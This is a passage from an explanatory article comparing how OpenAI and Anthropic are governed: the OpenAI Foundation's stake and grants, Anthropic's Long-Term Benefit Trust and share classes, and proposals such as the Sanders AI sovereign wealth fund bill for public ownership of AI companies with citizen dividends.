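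Public trading would also let many more investors sue over how the directors balance profit against the public benefit. They would need only $2 million of shares, instead of about $17 billion at the March valuation. Investors could use this right to defend the mission or to argue that the directors were giving too little weight to profit.

### How much the Foundation gives

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the New York Times on the Foundation's tax filing, which lists $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, held through a warrant. Earlier arguments about whether the nonprofit got a fair price for giving up the profit cap had no estimate of the warrant's value.

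The Foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In March 2026, Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That spending would include the first part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", or preparing society for the dangers of AI. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

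US law requires a private foundation, typically a charity that one family or company has endowed, to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is not a private foundation, but it's a useful comparison.

| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |
| Grants approved in eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
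| One year's payments at 5% | $8.35 billion | 5% |
| Whole commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | 15% |

The 2025 figure understates the Foundation's pace of giving, since it held the shares for only the last two months of that year. At the 2026 pace, which is a fairer measure, the Foundation would approve $1.5 billion in twelve months, or 0.9% of its assets at the end of 2025. Taylor gave no end date for the $25 billion commitment. The Foundation would have to spend all of it in three years to match the 5% rule. Over ten years, it would come to 1.5% of assets a year.

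The Foundation has good reasons to start slowly. A new organisation with few staff can easily waste billions. The Foundation's wealth is also almost entirely in shares of an unlisted company, which are harder to sell than listed shares. Waiting has been profitable so far. At the March valuation, a 22.3% stake was worth about $190 billion, about $50 billion more than the Foundation's shares were worth at the end of December. That gain is more than 1,000 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025.

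But the gain exists only on paper, and nearly all the Foundation's money is in one company. If an OpenAI model caused a disaster, the shares could collapse just when the victims needed help. Also, if Altman is even roughly right that AGI is close, money for biosecurity or for testing models is worth far more now than in ten years. Alzheimer's research can wait more easily, at least from a funder's point of view. The Foundation could therefore sell some shares early to pay for the urgent work and keep the rest.

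### Who chooses the causes

The Foundation's board sets the priorities, and the staff it hires develop the programmes. The life sciences programme covers Alzheimer's disease, public health data and underfunded deadly diseases. Its head, Jacob Trefethen, previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the AI resilience programme, which covers children's safety, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Other money goes to community groups and to helping workers adapt.

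Not For Private Gain accepts that these causes fit the mission. The choice of people and projects can still favour the company. For example, Zaremba's programme includes support for independent testing of AI models, and testers may hesitate to criticise OpenAI if they hope for a grant from the charity that controls it.

The Foundation may also pay for things the company would otherwise have bought. In June 2026 it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a group that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed company money, while OpenAI's contribution came from the Foundation. Not For Private Gain raises a similar concern about a proposal to give the US government 5% of AI companies, because OpenAI has not ruled out taking its part from the Foundation's shares.

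In April 2025 OpenAI convened a Nonprofit Commission to collect views on its philanthropy from a wide range of people, and later published the commission's independent findings. One recommendation led to the People-First AI Fund, which makes grants to community organisations. Taylor says the Foundation has also begun talking with unions, small business owners and civil society groups about jobs.

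Public advice has influenced where some of the money goes, but OpenAI convened the commission, and its recommendations did not bind the board. The attorneys general can act if the Foundation spends money outside its charitable purpose, but that purpose, benefiting all of humanity, is broad enough to cover almost any worthwhile cause. Neither the public nor the community groups that receive grants can vote on the budget or replace a director.

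## Control by a trust: Anthropic after its stock market listing

The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and owns about a fifth of the company, so it gains when OpenAI's value rises. Anthropic has separated control from financial interest more completely. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no part of Anthropic, can elect four of the company's seven directors. The trust has kept this power since Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company is now worth about $1.5 trillion.

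### How a trust that owns nothing elects directors

Anthropic amended its charter in 2023 to create Class T stock, which carries the right to elect certain directors but no claim on profits, and issued all of it to the trust. The trust now holds a single Class T share, and its power to elect directors does not shrink when Anthropic sells stock to others.

Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which has a goal instead of beneficiaries, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design it, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Most trusts hold property for named people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's trustees must use their power to make the company balance profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects.

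Anthropic phased in the trust's power. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and Anthropic promised that it would elect a majority within four years. The business ethics scholar Kingston dates the majority to April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned. His seat was still empty in late October, and until then the trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum writer's analysis of the charter then in force, reports that the chief executive had the casting vote if the board tied.

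The trustees also have a right to any information they reasonably need, though Anthropic may refuse a request to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also warn them before it takes certain major steps. Under the pre-listing charter, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. The warning gives the trustees time to press their directors to object, but they cannot block the step themselves.

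### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, remains. Another of the original five, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic listed.

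Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Anthropic pays the trustees but says they hold no equity and take no share of its profits.

The four current trustees know a great deal about economics, health and national security, but none has made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees can hire advisers, and their main job is to pick directors, but they may struggle to tell when managers are playing down a technical danger.

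### Five kinds of share

The listing added a second centre of power. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to give its founders a special voting share. The table shows the result, as Anthropic describes it in its registration statement.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
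|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

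The general vote elects the other three directors and settles most other shareholder questions. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, so they can win every time if they agree. If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Class F disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The public would then elect the three directors, but only gradually, because the whole board would switch to staggered three-year terms.

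According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, but neither has a general vote. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the listing, all of it Class N, which carries no general vote. (OpenAI's Class N shares, by contrast, carry the power to appoint directors.) Several of the seven also have leverage as suppliers of chips or computing capacity, because their contracts specify when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment.

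### Dismissing the chief executive

Anthropic listed almost exactly three years after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who at Anthropic could say no when profit and safety conflict. If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, the chief executive, only the board could dismiss him. The trust's four directors could outvote the other three if an ordinary majority is enough. Even if dismissed as chief executive, Amodei would probably stay on the board, because the founders' vote controls his seat.

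凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that the trust must designate one of its four directors for a separate approval procedure. If the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the employees.

Three directors answer to the trust alone and three to the founders, so chief executive Dario Amodei would have four of the seven votes if the designated director sided with him. The trust could try to replace that director, but the committee could object and the employees could then block the change. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do the committee's job, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, according to KSL's *Who controls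 powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

In 2023 OpenAI's employees overturned their board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic has also given its employees a formal vote, though only over one seat. The vote could make a dismissal more likely to last, since the trust would already have had to persuade the staff. But employees who own stock have money at risk, so the vote also gives weight to the financial interests that Anthropic tried to insulate the trustees from.

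### Delaying a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has built a model that would earn billions of dollars but may be dangerous. If the managers want to delay its release, outside investors can do little to stop them. The investors cannot replace any director without the founders' support, and the law lets directors of a public benefit corporation put safety ahead of revenue.

Anthropic's bills put more serious pressure on it. It has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, and Zinner reports that the share sale added about $117 billion. Together these sums would cover that year's commitments more than three times over, so Anthropic could probably afford to hold back one model for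 some months. It may not want to, as Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow its most advanced work only if the rest of the industry did the same.

The trustees would find it harder to get a delay if the managers wanted to go ahead. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but its power to do so is indirect. Anthropic states in its filing that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. The trustees can advise, and they can ask their directors to vote for a delay. Two of those directors, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, so a warning can reach the trust's appointees. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but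 the model might be on sale before the new directors took their seats. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release directly, which is an advantage when time is short.

The trust is better suited to slower decisions. Anthropic said in 2023 that it wanted the trustees to make sure, for example, that its leaders had good reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. It did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy.

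### Abolishing the trust

The trustees and the stockholders can agree to change the trust or end it. Anthropic's 2023 design also includes "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. The required majority rose as the trust gained power. The design let the trustees and the board amend the arrangement without the stockholders, but only until the trustees could elect most of the board.

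The size of the supermajority is much less certain. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a forum post, quotes an older charter with two alternatives. One required the support of the founders and of specified majorities of the investors' preferred stock. The other required 85% of all general votes, excluding the trust's. The writer was not sure that this clause was the failsafe Anthropic had described. In the September 2026 charter, loops found no way to override the trust, since turning its share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. So loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

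If the threshold is still 85% and the founders' share counts towards it, the founders start with 50.1% of the votes. To abolish the trust, they need another 34.9 percentage points from the Class A holders' 49.9, or about 70% of the Class A votes. The votes on the founders' own Class A shares count towards that 70%. Holders of slightly more than 30% of the Class A votes could stop them. Public shareholders could never abolish the trust without the founders, and Amazon and Google would have no vote unless the law required it.

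Mowshowitz writes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". The rule about the designated director supports a narrower claim. Founders and employees together can stop the trust from replacing a director who sides with the founders, and so prevent it from assembling a majority against them. They cannot install their own candidate in that seat, and nothing in the rule lets them abolish the trust. To abolish it, on the 85% assumption, they would have to own about 70% of the Class A stock between them or win over outside investors.

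The founders' position weakens with time, since Class F ends when enough of them leave, while Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after Class F ends. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

### The public benefit fund and the founders' pledges

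None of these voting rights gives the public any money. A month before the listing, Anthropic separately committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If Anthropic tripled in value and the board measured each rise from the original baseline, the fund could reach 13% in four steps. It could reach only 9%, in two steps, if each rise had to build on the last.

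The fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, which were worth about $75 billion at the November 20 closing price of $88.91. Anthropic suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and it mentions workers harmed by AI as an example of people in need. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

Anthropic decided against setting up a charity, so that it could switch between forms of giving. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, which makes the promise weaker than it looks. Until the fund gives something away, Anthropic in effect owns the shares. The legal protection for a charity's assets does not automatically cover a company's subsidiary. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive the money, according to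 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Unless the fund's rules provide otherwise, Anthropic's own board and managers make those decisions. The board also decides whether to add the extra 2%.

The founders' personal pledges are larger. Each of the seven has promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, so at the same price each pledge was worth about $17 billion and all seven were worth about $120 billion, or about 8% of the company. Anthropic says the fund and all earlier pledges total roughly 20%, so other pledges must account for about 7%.

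A personal pledge normally lets the giver choose the causes and the timing. The founders can also give away their shares without losing control, since a founder could donate 98% of their stock and still have a say over the Class F vote. Founders who lost influence with every donation might put off giving, but these founders don't have that reason to wait. The recipients would get money, and perhaps some Class A votes, while the founders kept their majority.

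### Guardians who choose their own successors

Anthropic argues for insulating its directors from stockholders because AI could harm people outside the company. Unlike customers, workers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain with a developer over terms. Directors who answer only to stockholders have little reason to consider harm to the public, while a trustee who owns no shares at least has no financial reason to ignore it.

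Investors may not suffer from the lack of votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listing with more than one class of share since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But investors accept weak voting rights most readily from companies they are eager to own, so the better companies may have been the ones able to list on those terms. The founders of such companies also usually have fortunes in the stock, so Ritter's figures are weak evidence about trustees who have no such stake.

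Outsiders cannot easily correct self-appointing trustees. Even if trustees are careless or grow too friendly with the managers who brief them, their colleagues can reappoint them every year. Morley and colleagues compare this system to hospital directors choosing their successors, but a hospital's patients can often go elsewhere, and an attorney general usually watches over its assets. Under the trust agreement, Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the trustees' duties. The public does not have this right, although the trust is supposed to be independent of the parties that do.

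| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the company's directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects four of seven, and the founders normally decide the other three |
| The guardian's financial stake | About 22% of the shares and a warrant | None |
| Who chooses the guardians | The Foundation's own board | The trustees, after consulting the company |
| Direct power to halt a release | Yes, through a committee | No |
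| Who can enforce the guardians' duties | Two state attorneys general | The company and some large stockholders |
| Who can end the guardian's power | The Foundation's board, after notice to California | Trustees and stockholders together, or a supermajority of stockholders alone |
| Shares set aside for public benefit | The Foundation's stake | A fund that Anthropic owns, and personal pledges |

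The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried worries about guardians whom a company's owners cannot remove, such as the OpenAI Foundation and the independent board that oversees Ben & Jerry's social mission. According to Fortune (2026), he considers Anthropic's trust the better model because a supermajority of investors can end it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique from the website AI Lab Watch, treats the same provision as the trust's main weakness because Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

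Both objections have merit, and raising the threshold would address one but worsen the other. Trustees have to please stockholders who can easily remove them, but if nobody can remove them, the public has to hope that they stay honest and competent. Because of the founders' share, ordinary investors probably can't use the failsafe without them. This protects the trust from a revolt by those investors, but makes it depend more on the seven founders, whose decisions it most needs to check.

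One solution would be to give someone other than investors the power to remove a trustee who neglects the mission, such as a court acting on a complaint from a public official. But a government could use that power to pressure the company. Publishing the trust agreement would be easier and carry much less risk. In October, loops asked Anthropic to publish it, along with a separate voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint.

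## Public ownership of AI companies and dividends for citizens

People who might benefit from the OpenAI Foundation's money or the Anthropic founders' pledges must wait for someone to decide to give them money. Shareholders are in a stronger position, because a company that pays a dividend must pay it on every share of the same class. Several proposals would therefore make the public a shareholder in AI companies. In most of them, a public wealth fund, which holds shares or other assets on the public's behalf, would own part of the companies and pay citizens from the returns. In one, people would buy the shares themselves.

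### Four designs

Altman described the earliest of the four in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. His American Equity Fund would collect two taxes every year. Companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Every adult citizen would receive dollars and shares from the fund each year. Altman started from $50 trillion of American companies and $30 trillion of private land, assumed that both would roughly double in a decade, and allowed for the taxes lowering those values somewhat. He estimated that each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year. Because the fund would draw on the whole economy, it would still have money if competition kept AI developers' profits low.

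OpenAI returned to the subject in April 2026 with a policy paper. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which introduces the paper, describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". One of them, the Public Wealth Fund, would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could distribute the returns to American households, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same percentage to a fund modelled on Alaska's.

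Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on June 18, 2026, goes much further. It would impose a one-time tax that gives a public fund half of every large AI company, and a commission would vote the fund's shares.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a model closer to existing practice. Private companies would build AGI under the laws of their home country, and people, funds and governments anywhere could buy shares in them. Bostrom argues that this would include more of the world than a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project, and would need much less new agreement between governments than an international laboratory like CERN.

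| | American Equity Fund | Public Wealth Fund and 5% offer | Sanders bill | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of shares | Yearly tax on large companies, paid in stock | Gifts from developers | One-time tax, paid in new stock | Investors buy them |
| Votes | No special rule | Not settled in public | A public commission casts them | Whatever votes the shares carry |
| Payout | Dollars and shares every year | Returns could go to households | Up to 5% of the fund's value a year | Dividends and any rise in price |
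| Who benefits | Adult US citizens | US households | People in the United States | Anyone with money to invest |

Scott Stanford complains in an op-ed for The Information that the recent American proposals leave the equity with the government and do not explain how a citizen would get or hold a stake. Altman's 2021 design, by contrast, put shares into people's own accounts. The Trump administration has considered both approaches. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that Congress created for children in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Shares in personal accounts are harder for a later government to take, but their owners can sell them and spend the money, which leaves nothing for the next generation. A fund can keep its capital indefinitely if politicians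 leave it alone.

Neither side had announced an agreement on the 5% offer by early December. In July a person familiar with the talks described them to Axios as very preliminary. In late August the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that the White House had published no details as of July. Axios expected that a deal would need an act of Congress, but the administration had bypassed Congress before. It took stakes in more than a dozen companies, partly by using the Defense Production Act and by converting government loans into shares, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. It acquired its 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel through the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, but AI developers have no comparable grants or loans to convert.

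### What the Sanders bill would require

The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, which would include Nvidia as well as OpenAI. It counts four kinds of business as AI: large data centres, the chips and other hardware inside them, advanced robotics, and AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust as training methods improve.

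A covered company would pay the tax in new shares rather than cash. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more to the fund, which would then own half the company. This would halve existing shareholders' stakes, so someone who owned 10% of the company would own 5%.

AI companies that also run other businesses would first have to split. Within 90 days, the AI business would have to stop all other work, share no directors with other firms, and have no owner that runs a different kind of business. Google would have to separate its AI work from its advertising, and 90 days is very little time for such a large company to divide its staff, contracts and data centres. Google and Amazon would probably also have to sell their shares in Anthropic.

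Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, could not own AI stocks, and could not work for a covered company for five years afterwards. The bill instructs them to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The commissioners would also place representatives on each company's board, and nobody could sue those representatives for putting these goals ahead of profit.

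The fund would receive half of each class of stock, including the special classes that determine who controls Anthropic and OpenAI. Read literally, the bill would make Anthropic issue a second Class T share, so the fund and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would each hold half the power to elect four of the seven directors. The OpenAI Foundation would likewise no longer be the only holder of the shares used to appoint OpenAI's board. The bill is meant to give the public control, but it would also weaken the existing guardians of both companies' missions, and the fund might deadlock with them over who sits on each board.

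Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports. Half the votes would let the fund block a proposal that needs a majority of shareholders, but not pass one. However, shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model or replace workers with software. The fund's directors would have more influence than its votes, but they could reject only decisions that managers bring to the board.

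Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### What each person would receive

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The multiplication is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people.

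The $7 trillion figure is harder to check. It implies that the covered businesses are worth $14 trillion. In June, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, were together worth about $3.6 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026). Most of the fund's value would therefore have to come from chipmakers, data centres and the AI businesses of companies such as Google.

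A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation and $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The table applies the same 5% yearly payout to stakes of different sizes.

| The public's stake | Value | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all covered companies, on Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
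| Half of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (June) | $1.8 trillion | $90 billion | $265 |
| 5% of the same three | $180 billion | $9 billion | $26 |
| 5% of OpenAI (November) | $62.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9 |

OpenAI would have to be worth $136 trillion, more than the world produces in a year, for its 5% stake alone to pay everyone $1,000 a year. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration. A payment of about $9 per person a year gives their view some support. A defender can fairly answer that the stake is insurance and would grow in the same future where people would need it, but even if OpenAI became ten times as valuable, the payment would be only about $92 a year.

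All these sums assume that the fund has cash to pay out. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. A company has to pay the same dividend to its private shareholders as to the fund. For its shares to yield 5%, OpenAI would have to pay all its owners $62.5 billion a year. Deutscher reports that its annualised revenue in the third quarter was $50 billion, so it could not make such a payment even if it had no costs. Any cash it did pay out would leave less for compute.

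The bill also guarantees less than its supporters suggest. It authorises Congress to appropriate up to 5% of the fund's value each year for direct payments and for services such as health care, education and housing, but Congress would still have to vote for the money and choose how to divide it. States with similar funds have made different choices, and Fortune (2026) points out that Texas and New Mexico have mainly used theirs for education.

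### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from the Alaska Permanent Fund since 1982. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into the fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but may not spend it without another amendment. The fund buys shares, bonds and property around the world, so its returns no longer depend on Alaskan oil. It holds more than $89 billion, according to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

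Adults and children receive the same amount. To qualify, a person must have lived in Alaska for all of the previous calendar year and intend to stay. Some people with criminal convictions lose that year's payment. The state first planned to pay long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck the plan down in 1982 as unequal treatment of newcomers.

Economists have used Alaska's dividend to test whether people work less when everyone gets free money. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a group of other states where employment had followed a similar path before the dividend began. After 1982, the share of Alaskans with a job stayed in line with the comparison group, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, but that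 Alaskans also spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more staff. In *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer later studied the months just after each payment and found signs of both effects, with women in particular working somewhat fewer hours.

The finding is good evidence about a payment of $1,000 or $2,000 a year, which is what Sanders's fund might provide. Nobody can live on that amount, so the finding is weak evidence about Altman's $13,500, or about a dividend that has to replace wages because employers no longer need the workers.

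Alaska also shows that politicians can cut a dividend. A formula in state law used to set the amount, but in 2016 the governor, facing a budget gap after oil prices fell, vetoed about half of it. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature has to approve the money each time, whatever the formula produces. Payments have since varied widely. They fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, and were $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but doesn't give residents a right to a dividend. Sanders's fund would have even less protection, because Congress would create it by ordinary law and could abolish it the same way.

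### Owning what the government regulates

Critics most often object that the government would own companies it also oversees. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, argues that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, and cannot stay neutral if it also owns them. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Sanders's approach "absolutely nutty" in an interview with The Center Square. He expects the current owners to keep control while the government acquires a conflict of interest, and would rather tax the companies and build a separate public AI service.

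The timing of OpenAI's offer illustrates the problem. The offer was reported days after the US government had delayed the release of GPT-5.6, while the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. A government with a stake in OpenAI would have had a financial reason to approve their release.

The government already has a financial interest in AI companies, though, because it taxes their profits. Suppose that releasing a model would add $10 billion to a developer's taxable profit. At the federal rate of 21%, the government would collect $2.1 billion without owning any shares. A 5% stake would add a claim on about $0.4 billion of the remaining profit, which would increase the conflict of interest only modestly. The 50% stake Sanders proposes would add a claim on almost $4 billion, nearly tripling the government's financial interest in the release.

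Owning shares also puts a different kind of pressure on the government than collecting taxes does. Tax revenue arrives slowly and from thousands of companies, but a share price can fall the same day a regulator announces a delay. If the shares are held in children's accounts, millions of parents will see the loss. A stake in one developer would also give the government a reason to favour that developer over its competitors, which is a good argument for Altman's condition that all developers contribute.

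Norway avoids most of this conflict because its national fund may invest only abroad, so the ministries that regulate Norwegian companies are not protecting the fund's investments. An American fund that owned shares in American developers could not do the same. It could hold non-voting shares and be run by people with no role in regulation. The government would still be tempted to protect its investment, but it would lose the easiest means of doing so.

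### Who would cast the public's votes

Sanders would not accept non-voting shares, because control is half the purpose of his bill. But a president who could influence the commission would gain a say in what chatbots tell hundreds of millions of people. The leaders of the majority in each chamber supply all the lists of candidates, so a party that holds Congress and the presidency could choose all seven commissioners, including sympathetic independents for the seats its own members may not fill. The bill allows the president to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct, but the Supreme Court has cut back such protections for other officials in recent years.

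The government's handling of its existing stakes raises concerns. Fortune (2026) reports that when the administration took its shares in Intel, it dropped the conditions on an earlier $2.2 billion grant that would have let it reclaim money or share in profits. Accounts in President Trump's name began buying Intel stock some months later. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says Trump's children manage the assets in a trust. There are no public securities filings for the stakes in unlisted companies. The Intel investment has done very well, however, with shares up nearly 400% by July 2026.

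Sanders's bill has much stricter disclosure rules. The commission would have to publish all its votes at least once a quarter and describe its significant positions once a year. This would expose crude favouritism but not private pressure, such as a phone call to a chief executive who knows that the caller controls half the company.

A fund that owned half of every developer could in theory stop them from racing. It would gain nothing when one developer beat another to market, and it would lose money if rushing caused a disaster. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates competitors. The rule is meant to prevent price-fixing, but it might also stop the commission from having two developers delay their most dangerous models together. Congress could fix this by adding an exception for safety.

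### Dilution, the courts and moving abroad

Altman's 2021 tax would halve the stake of a company's original owners in about 27 years if they bought no more shares. Sanders's tax would halve it at once and reduce it further whenever the company raised money by selling shares. For every share sold to an investor or given to an employee, the company would have to issue another to the fund. If a developer worth $1 trillion and half owned by the fund sold $100 billion of new shares to pay for data centres, the fund and the existing private owners would normally each fall from 50% to about 45%. Under the bill, the fund would stay at 50% and the existing private owners would fall to about 41%. OpenAI raised more than $100 billion in March 2026 alone, so this rule could be nearly as important to investors as the initial tax.

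The Congressional Research Service notes that if the bill passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge the tax as unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. Courts very rarely treat a tax as a taking, but they might examine more closely a tax that demands half of a company's stock, with its voting rights, instead of money. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay farmers for raisins it took under a price-support programme.

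The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax other than an income tax among the states by population, which would be impractical here. A tax on owning property can count as direct. The bill probably calls its levy an excise tax on AI activity because an excise only has to be uniform across the country. But the amount depends on the company's equity, not its level of AI activity, so the levy may still count as a direct tax. A gift of 5% avoids these questions if it is voluntary, but it may not be when the recipient can delay the giver's products.

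Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told The Center Square that the tax could drive AI companies overseas. Under the bill, however, an American developer bought by a foreign company would still be treated as American if its old shareholders held more than half of the new company, or if its managers remained mainly in the United States and it did significant business there. Companies with substantial business in their new country would be exempt from this rule. Data centres are also hard to move, and other governments might impose their own taxes.

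These rules don't stop founders from starting companies abroad. A founder choosing between London and San Francisco would know that an American company with $199 million of AI revenue owes nothing, while one with $201 million owes a 50% stake. A gradual scale, or a tax only on value above some very high level, would reduce the incentive to start abroad.

### If share prices fall

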